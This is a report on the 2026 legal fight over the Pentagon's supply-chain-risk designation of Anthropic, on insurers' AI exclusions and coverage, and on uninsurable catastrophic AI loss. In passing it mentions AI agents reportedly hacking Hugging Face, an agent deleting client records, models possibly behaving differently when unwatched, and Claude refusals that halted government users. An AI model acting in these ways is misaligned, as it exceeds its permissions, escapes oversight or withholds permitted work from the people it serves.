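American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public terms and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision. With those restrictions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

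That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an any-lawful-use clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

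Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill the wrong people. He objected to mass surveillance partly because, he said, nobody had written the law with AI in mind. For example, agencies can buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant. A human analyst can study only a few people this way, but a model could study almost everyone, and "all lawful uses" might permit that.

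The restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the company's government models or block a forbidden request.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defense. The threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use while the second treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on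 February 26.

### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

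Taken literally, this would have affected Anthropic's most important partners. Amazon and Google each owned at least a tenth of its stock, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), and both sell cloud computing to the Pentagon.

The Treasury, the State Department and others began dropping Claude within days. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they stood, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the yearly value of its Pentagon agreement. The threat to its other business gave the government far more leverage than the contract did.

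Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the formal justification afterwards. In a four-page memo on March 2, he called the company an unacceptable national security threat. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes, two courts

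Hegseth relied on two statutes that Congress wrote mainly to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. They look similar, but their differences mattered in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
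| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions to, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions to, take data from, or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Findings the Pentagon must make | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require advance notice | Required first, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
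| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic therefore sued in both courts on March 9. The case in San Francisco covered the first designation, Trump's order, and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The case in Washington covered only the second designation. To get back into the Pentagon's supply chain through the courts, Anthropic had to win both cases.

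On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a temporary injunction against the measures challenged in her court. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to another developer by lawful means. The government appealed on April 2 without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

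On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. It decided only who would suffer more from a mistake in the meantime, and had not yet ruled on whether the designation was legal. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. Defense contractors therefore still couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work, although Lin's order let civilian agencies keep buying it.

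At the D.C. Circuit's hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern applies to every frontier model, including the ones the Pentagon wanted to buy instead, because nobody fully understands how any of them work. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

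### The California ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She ruled on several grounds, some of which would matter to any developer that disagrees with a government customer.

The first was retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon argued that it would have seen the same risk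 if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this, since the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and called the company a security risk only after the argument became public.

The government has more freedom to react to speech as a buyer or employer than as a regulator of the public. Lin held that this freedom didn't apply, because banning contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic went far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test.

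The second ground was due process. The government had punished Anthropic without disclosing the evidence or letting it respond. This mattered because Michael's memo wrongly warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model, it has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The government later dropped the claim about mid-operation interference and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

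Lin also held that § 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, because she read it as covering secret sabotage, not an open argument over contract terms. A supplier planning to tamper with a product would have good reason not to announce its objections first.

The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed he had considered one. The government conceded that no statute authorized his ban on all commercial activity with the company.

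Anthropic lost parts of the case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the order. No appeals court appears to have reviewed her August ruling.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented. The court said the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

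The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that these refusals had stopped government users more than once. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a particular military operation. The Pentagon therefore couldn't be sure Claude would do what it needed.

Lin had considered the same incidents minor. In one, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

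The statutes' wording probably explains part of the disagreement. Anthropic fits the term "any person" more easily than "adversary", and a developer that trains its model to refuse orders arguably does "manipulate" how the model operates. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests that Congress had something more sinister in mind. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

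The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, so the First Amendment did not protect the company. The majority also thought the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly explaining its decision and letting Anthropic contest it afterwards.

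The majority's reasoning could cover many products, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests and many suppliers argue with customers about what a contract permits. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint in the title of its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Because of the ruling, Anthropic may also lose business that the designation does not cover. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor could lawfully use Claude for a hospital client and another model for the Pentagon. Hegseth had no power to order a wider boycott, but cautious companies could still ban Claude entirely, because that may be cheaper than proving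 to an auditor that nobody mixed up the two models.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive, and expects it to rehear this one. As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case.

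### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The Pentagon's best argument is that the elected president and Congress, rather than Amodei, should decide how the country fights and what surveillance is legal. If every supplier could add its own rules of war, a commander might need to consult a dozen companies' policies before using the equipment. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a forbidden use. The delay would be intolerable during a missile attack. Some naval guns can already fire at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow.

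Vague terms make the problem worse. Reasonable people can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and the Pentagon would not want to discover the vendor's view during an operation. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

Anthropic's brief says that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and that the company has never challenged this right. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic objects to the use of an anti-sabotage law against an American company over its public statements and negotiating position.

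A developer also knows things about its product that the buyer doesn't. A crane manufacturer that says its crane can't safely lift 20 tons isn't taking over the builder's authority. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons was largely a warning of this kind. The surveillance restriction was closer to a political judgment, and the Pentagon had more reason to resent it.

The Pentagon's argument justifies refusing to buy Claude, but not most of what the government did next. Preventing a vendor from interfering with military operations didn't require the government to stop the Treasury from using Claude or forbid a defense contractor to use it for accounting. The Pentagon's one legitimate difficulty was that Claude might remain inside products it bought from other companies. But Lin found that Michael's memo didn't mention this, and that ordinary purchasing rules already seemed to provide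 ways to handle risky subcontractors.

### What rival developers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's order. It said it had kept prohibitions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. However, the contract let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

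These limits are weaker than Anthropic's because they depend on rules the government writes. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that its contract referred to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so later changes to those rules wouldn't loosen the limits. Even so, the contract wouldn't prohibit anything that was already legal.

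OpenAI did keep more practical control in one respect. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep cleared employees involved. A filter can block a forbidden request, whereas Anthropic's contract terms could only make the request a breach. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Oddly, the Pentagon accepted this arrangement while accusing Anthropic of having a hidden means of control.

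Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work a few days before the deadline. In April, Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". That contract reportedly states that the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

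Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier models away from the military, because the Pentagon had several other suppliers, each with a reason to accept terms that a competitor had rejected. A developer can hold out alone only if its model is much better than the alternatives. This may be why the government kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, its powerful cybersecurity model. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

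### The right to refuse and the right not to buy

Lin's ruling protects a developer that publicly explains its safety restrictions. The government can't retaliate by blacklisting the company across every agency or by ordering private businesses not to deal with it. If she is right, developers can warn the public about military AI without risking all their federal business. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves this protection in doubt, because the government can usually cite a contract dispute, rather than the criticism, as its reason for acting.

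Neither ruling gives a developer the right to sell the government a model with use restrictions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". When agencies invite bids, they can require developers to allow any lawful use, as GSA did in the clause it drafted during the dispute, and a developer that objects can decline to bid. A court order requiring the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms would let a supplier set military policy, and Anthropic has not asked for that.

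A company's own restrictions are therefore a poor substitute for a law against mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because they bind the government only while it chooses to use that company's product. Congress could pass restrictions that apply to any model the government buys.

A future defense secretary could also use § 4713 to demand more safety. If a developer's security was so poor that a foreign spy could plant a hidden function in its next model, the secretary could exclude the model until the developer fixed the problem. That exclusion would fit the statute much better than the case against Anthropic, because it would involve an actual risk of sabotage.

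## How insurers exclude, price and set conditions for AI risk

An insurer can also refuse to cover a company until it fixes a safety problem. So far, though, insurers have mostly responded to AI by seeking the right to exclude it from their policies. Only a few have required customers to test their AI systems before getting coverage.

### How an insurer can change what a company does

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else will pay for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. It costs insurers money, so they try to limit it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when these efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but didn't fund the research.

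An insurer has seven main tools:

- Application questions. The insurer asks which AI systems the company uses and who checks their work. If the company lies, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy.
- Required controls. The policy might require a human to approve every payment that an AI agent makes.
- Price. A safer company pays a lower premium.
- Limits and deductibles. The company pays for small losses and for anything above the policy's limit, so it keeps some reason to prevent both.
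- Audits. An inspector checks that the controls exist and still work.
- Exclusions. The policy's wording removes a risk from the insurance.
- Refusal. The insurer turns the customer away.

Premiums can reward precautions only if the insurer can see them. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $10 million loss, and a monitoring system that costs $60,000 a year would halve that chance. The expected loss would fall from $200,000 to $100,000, so an insurer could offer a discount of up to $100,000, and the company would gain by installing the system. But if half the insurer's customers have such a system and the insurer can't tell which half, it has to charge everyone about $150,000, and installing the system doesn't lower a company's premium.

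The seven tools work only on companies that need the policy. Smaller companies often do, because their customers or lenders insist on insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an extreme example from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off Iranian oil cargoes from the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require. Shipowners stopped loading oil they couldn't unload, and Iran's exports plummeted. A startup that sells software to hospitals may depend on its insurer almost as much, but a developer with billions of dollars doesn't. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) points out that liability insurance also matters only to a company that expects to be liable.

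Many of the conditions are still unsettled. In a leaflet for buyers, the insurer Chubb suggests asking which controls insurers expect and whether they will "become binding requirements".

### The three standard exclusions

Most American businesses carry a commercial general liability policy, which pays if they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs such as defamation. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so they often covered AI-related claims by default, which insurers call "silent AI".

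Many insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. An insurer can attach them to some customers' policies and not to others.

| Form | What it changes | What it removes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability policy | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A builder relies on an AI-written calculation and a wall collapses |
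| CG 40 48 | General liability policy | Personal and advertising injury only | A shop's chatbot falsely calls a customer a thief |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage | A part designed with AI fails after the manufacturer sells it |

The forms all define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The word "responses" makes this definition broader than it looks. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, imagines a badly calibrated vision system that approves a whole run of defective goods and causes thousands of identical claims. Few engineers would call that system generative, but an insurer could argue that "pass" and "fail" are responses.

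### How far "arising out of" may stretch

The exclusions apply to injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Courts in many states read that phrase as requiring only a loose causal connection, so AI may not have to be the main cause, or even a large one. According to Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a contractor who used AI for one estimate and did everything else by hand could have a later claim excluded.

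Human review may not protect a contractor's cover either. *What construction companies should know*, from the insurance broker Gallagher, describes an AI-assisted engineering drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. Staff had reviewed and approved the drawing, but the insurer could still argue that the loss arose out of generative AI. If that argument succeeded, it would be bad for safety, because the contractor would lose the same cover whether or not anyone had checked the drawing.

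The forms also don't specify whose AI has to be involved. If parents sued a school for failing to stop a gunman who planned his attack with a chatbot, the school's insurer could try to invoke CG 40 47 even if the school had never used AI. A judge would probably resist so broad a reading. Courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and an insurer may have to defend a whole lawsuit even if only some of its allegations involve AI, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. A lawyer said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that there was no leading case on the new wording as of July 2026.

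### W.R. Berkley's broader wording

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, professional mistakes, and the management of employee benefit plans. It removes coverage for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, as quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents.

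Berkley's exclusion is broader than ISO's, partly because it applies to all AI, not only generative AI. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, exclusions of this type can reach a company's failure to spot AI content made by someone else, its statements to investors about AI, and government investigations into how it manages AI risk. They can also exclude claims that the company's AI training, policies or controls were inadequate, which are among the claims an insurer acting as a safety regulator would most want to prevent.

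The word "alleged" is also a problem. CSIS objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could strip a defendant of its insurance just by mentioning AI in the complaint. But the lawyer usually wants the defendant to stay insured, because an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay. A lawyer who knows about the exclusion therefore has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint, and the public may learn less about what the AI did.

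The law firm Haynes Boone tells buyers that insurance policies are negotiable, so they can sometimes get better terms. It cites a policy that excludes any claim "in any way involving" generative AI. That phrase sounds even broader than "arising out of", but the exclusion covers only the insured company's own use of AI, so it would not affect the school in the example above.

An exclusion can encourage caution, because a company with enough money to lose has more reason to prevent AI accidents if it must pay for them itself. But without that coverage, a small company may be unable to compensate the people it harms.

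### How many policies contain an AI exclusion?

There is no public count of insurers adopting the ISO forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know the number. The available figures are for filings, in which an insurer submits a form to a state regulator so that it can use the form later.

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026. Of those, 2,369 were in force, and Minnesota was the only state without one. These are state-level records, so an insurer that files in 30 states can account for 30 or more of them. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the 2,369 records, but its headline incorrectly refers to filings as policies. The article names Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG as five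 large insurers that had filed by April. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers in all.

Regulators have rarely rejected generative AI exclusions. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports an analysis by the data company Insuraviews of forms filed between January 1 and April 21. Regulators had approved over 41% of the exclusions and rejected fewer than 1%, for reasons that included overly broad wording and inadequate or missing definitions. The Information reported an approval rate of over 80%, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The rates may differ because some filings were still awaiting a decision, or because the two counts covered different insurers.

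Insurers may not use an exclusion even after it is approved. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. An insurer that excludes AI may also lose customers to one that doesn't, since almost every business now uses AI for something. In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to the think tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has a commercial reason to say this, because Marsh's clients buy insurance, but the disputes over "arising out of" suggest he is right.

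### Insurance that expressly covers AI

Some insurers sell affirmative cover, meaning that the policy expressly insures an AI risk. The table shows how differently four sellers go about it.

| Seller | Customers | What the policy pays for | What the seller checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Companies with an AI system whose accuracy they can measure | Performance below an agreed level | The system's performance |
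| Armilla | Businesses that rely on AI systems | Poor performance, false answers and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | The system's performance |
| Testudo | Businesses that use another company's generative AI | Claims over injuries, errors, defamation, copyright and leaked data | No "invasive" audits |
| AIUC | Companies with AI agents | Losses caused by agents, up to $50 million | Certification against a safety standard, with outside tests every quarter |

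Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay if an AI system misses a target agreed with the customer, such as a maximum error rate. This gives the insurer good reason to test the system thoroughly before signing. For example, Munich Re itself evaluated a mortgage-screening tool that it insures. But this kind of policy suits narrow tasks with a right answer. Nobody can state an acceptable error rate for everything a general-purpose chatbot might say, let alone for everything an agent might do with login credentials.

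AIUC comes closest to acting as a safety regulator. It makes its insurance conditional on AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Outsiders test the agent every quarter, which matters because a developer can change the underlying model several times a year. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. AIUC's founders and Trout argued that insurance could make AI safer, as it did with fire in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia (Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*). The founders profit if people believe this, but insurers did shape fire safety. They founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became law in much of the United States.

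AIUC-1 faces a trade-off, because a strict standard would reduce claims but drive away customers. Testudo promotes its lack of time-consuming audits as an advantage, which it probably is for a small business with one customer service chatbot. Other insurers rely on questions. Beazley's underwriters, for example, ask how a company governs its AI as a condition of cover.

Affirmative AI cover is in its early stages and not yet widely adopted, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*. Existing policy limits could pay for many accidents at a single business, such as an AI agent deleting a client's records, but they look small beside the largest AI lawsuits, which already involve billions of dollars.

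### Did cyber insurers make companies more secure?

The best evidence on whether insurers can regulate AI comes from cyber insurance, which covers a similar risk and is about 20 years older. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) recall in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that in October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and then reward customers who took them, as fire insurers had rewarded customers who installed sprinklers.

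Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the cyber insurance market grew but did little to improve security. Most insurers based prices on a company's revenue and industry, and learned about its defenses from questionnaires instead of technical tests. They also knew too little about the threat, and a surge in ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, surprised them in 2019 and 2020 and forced large price increases. Some may have avoided collecting detailed records of attacks because people suing their customers could demand to see them.

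Studies of insurers' own documents mostly support this account. In 2017 Daniel Woods and colleagues compared 24 application forms from British and American insurers with two widely used lists of security controls, and found a gap between the forms' questions and the lists' recommendations. In 2019 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied policies, questionnaires and pricing formulas that insurers had filed with state regulators. The formulas usually set a starting price based on a company's size, and many then adjusted it for the company's security. These studies show what insurers asked and charged, but not whether their customers suffered fewer attacks.

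Evidence about outcomes is scarcer and harder to interpret. In 2023 the broker Marsh matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Companies that had "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Companies that used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, were only 1.4 times less likely, and only if they used it for all their important accounts. Insurers could therefore learn something useful from their data. But companies that take one precaution often take others too, and the comparison doesn't prove that insurance made anyone safer.

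Tom Meurs, a Dutch researcher, found that ransoms in more than 400 ransomware attacks were about 2.8 times as high when the victim had insurance, a sign of moral hazard. Insured companies may differ from uninsured ones in other ways, but criminals also have a reason to demand more from a victim whose insurer will pay.

The strongest evidence in the insurers' favor is multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that some policies require it, but add that a company can say it complies and still forget to protect a few old accounts, the kind of lapse that mattered in Marsh's data.

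This suggests that insurers can spread a precaution if it is cheap, clearly useful and easy to check. Candidates for AI include requiring human approval for large payments and keeping records that an agent can't alter. An underwriter could check either in an afternoon. It is much harder to check whether an agent will behave the same way when it thinks nobody is watching, and developers haven't settled how to do this.

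Accidental failures of AI might be easier to predict than attacks by hackers, who change tactics to get around new defenses. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this in theory but think the technology changes too quickly for old data to help much outside narrow, established uses. Trout is more hopeful that insurers could help prevent catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers, since those customers have little reason to demand better precautions. But Trout thinks insurers won't do this by default, and that the government would need to require frontier developers to buy carefully designed insurance.

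### Excluding what they can't price

Insurers may be excluding or capping AI risk simply because they can't price it, with little thought of changing anyone's behavior. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know roughly how often losses happen and how large they are. AI losses have ranged from C$812, which Air Canada owed after its chatbot misinformed a passenger, to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement, so a premium based on their average would be little better than a guess.

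Insurers' statements support this explanation. CSIS cites a survey of 144 participants in Lloyd's, the London insurance market. According to the survey, most answers rested on opinion instead of data, because insurers often don't know whether customers use AI. The reinsurer Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

Insurers also worry that one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. A warehouse fire in Ohio doesn't start one in Texas, so an insurer can use premiums from both to pay for either, but two companies that use the same model may suffer the same failure on the same day. The next round of exclusions may concern agents. Verisk confirmed on July 10 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, eleven days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

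The wording of the ISO forms is perhaps the best evidence. CG 40 47 has no exception for companies that keep logs, test their systems and have a way to shut them down, though an insurer that wanted safer customers could include one. Careful and reckless companies therefore lose the same cover under the form, although an underwriter can choose to attach it only to the reckless companies' policies.

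CSIS describes this as regulation "by withdrawal", and it wants governments to license independent organizations to verify AI systems so that insurers have something to rely on. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed that idea, sponsored the CSIS report. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and that a separate AI market will develop as the cyber market did. The new sellers give their argument some support. The insurer CFC, for example, added express AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. But the cyber market took about two decades to mature and grew large without making most of its customers demonstrably safer.

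Exclusions could still become safety conditions. The Insuraviews analysts expect insurers to split them into blanket exclusions and narrower ones that restore cover for AI use if the company discloses it and an auditor can check it. Businesses that need this cover would then have to document their AI systems.

### Insurance for frontier developers

Most of the new products are for businesses that use AI, not for the companies that train frontier models. Testudo won't insure generative AI developers or companies that customize a foundation model into a specific product. It says these companies are covered by their existing technology policies. AXA XL offers an addition to its cyber policy for companies developing their own generative models. According to Life Insurance International, it covers risks such as attackers tampering with the training data. That is useful to a bank training its own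 model, but it would not cover most of the harm a frontier model could do.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. That maximum is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright case. CSIS says Anthropic is paying that amount from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

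Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can help a company save for a disaster, and it may pass some of the risk to outside insurers. But if no outsider takes on any risk, an audit demanded by the captive would amount to the developer auditing itself.

Insurers also have difficulty judging frontier models when access is restricted. Anthropic limits its cybersecurity model Mythos to a group of vetted users, which keeps it away from criminals but also prevents underwriters from seeing what it can do. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

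An insurer might have more influence over a developer through the developer's customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, so a business that deploys its models bears much of the remaining risk and has a reason to insure it. If insurers refused to cover agents built on a model that had failed a safety test, the developer could lose sales. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and even large customers report accepting terms from them that they would refuse from other suppliers, so a business might use the model uninsured rather than give it up.

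Developers have shown some interest in working with insurers. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic helped AIUC, Aon and several insurers write a July 2026 report that recommended an anonymous database of AI incidents, though this doesn't oblige either developer to do anything.

As of early December 2026, no insurer appears to have publicly disclosed any safety requirement it imposed on a frontier developer. The reporting on OpenAI's policy gives its size and broker, but not whether the insurers asked for an audit or a test of the company's sandboxes. They may have done so without disclosing it, since neither side has to publish the terms of an insurance policy.

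## When the loss exceeds what developers and insurers can pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. It then has too little reason to be careful, because other people will bear part of the loss. The usual example is an uninsured driver with an empty bank account, but a developer with $100 billion in assets is also judgment-proof if it causes a $1 trillion loss.

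### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a developer's models have a 1% yearly chance of causing that $1 trillion loss. The expected cost to society is $10 billion a year. The developer is worth $100 billion and can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. It has no financial reason to prevent the other $9 billion of expected harm.

Suppose the developer could halve the risk with a containment system that costs $2 billion a year. The system would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year, so leaving it out is negligent under Learned Hand's formula. But it would save the developer only $500 million a year in expected damages, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. A court could find the developer negligent after the catastrophe, but the company would be bankrupt either way.

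The people who run AI companies presumably don't want to cause a catastrophe, regardless of how much a court could make them pay. This offers some protection, but less if they think the danger is small or expect a competitor to take the same risk anyway.

The $100 billion figure is fairly realistic. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. Its valuation was $965 billion, but that depends largely on future profits, which could disappear after an accident that shut down its models. Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and in a bankruptcy its computing suppliers could claim for broken contracts.

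Voluntary insurance doesn't cover the shortfall. A company worth $100 billion has no financial reason to buy $1 trillion of cover, because the last $900 billion would protect victims rather than shareholders. Trout includes this problem, known as judgment-proofness, among the distortions that affect whether insurance reduces harm.

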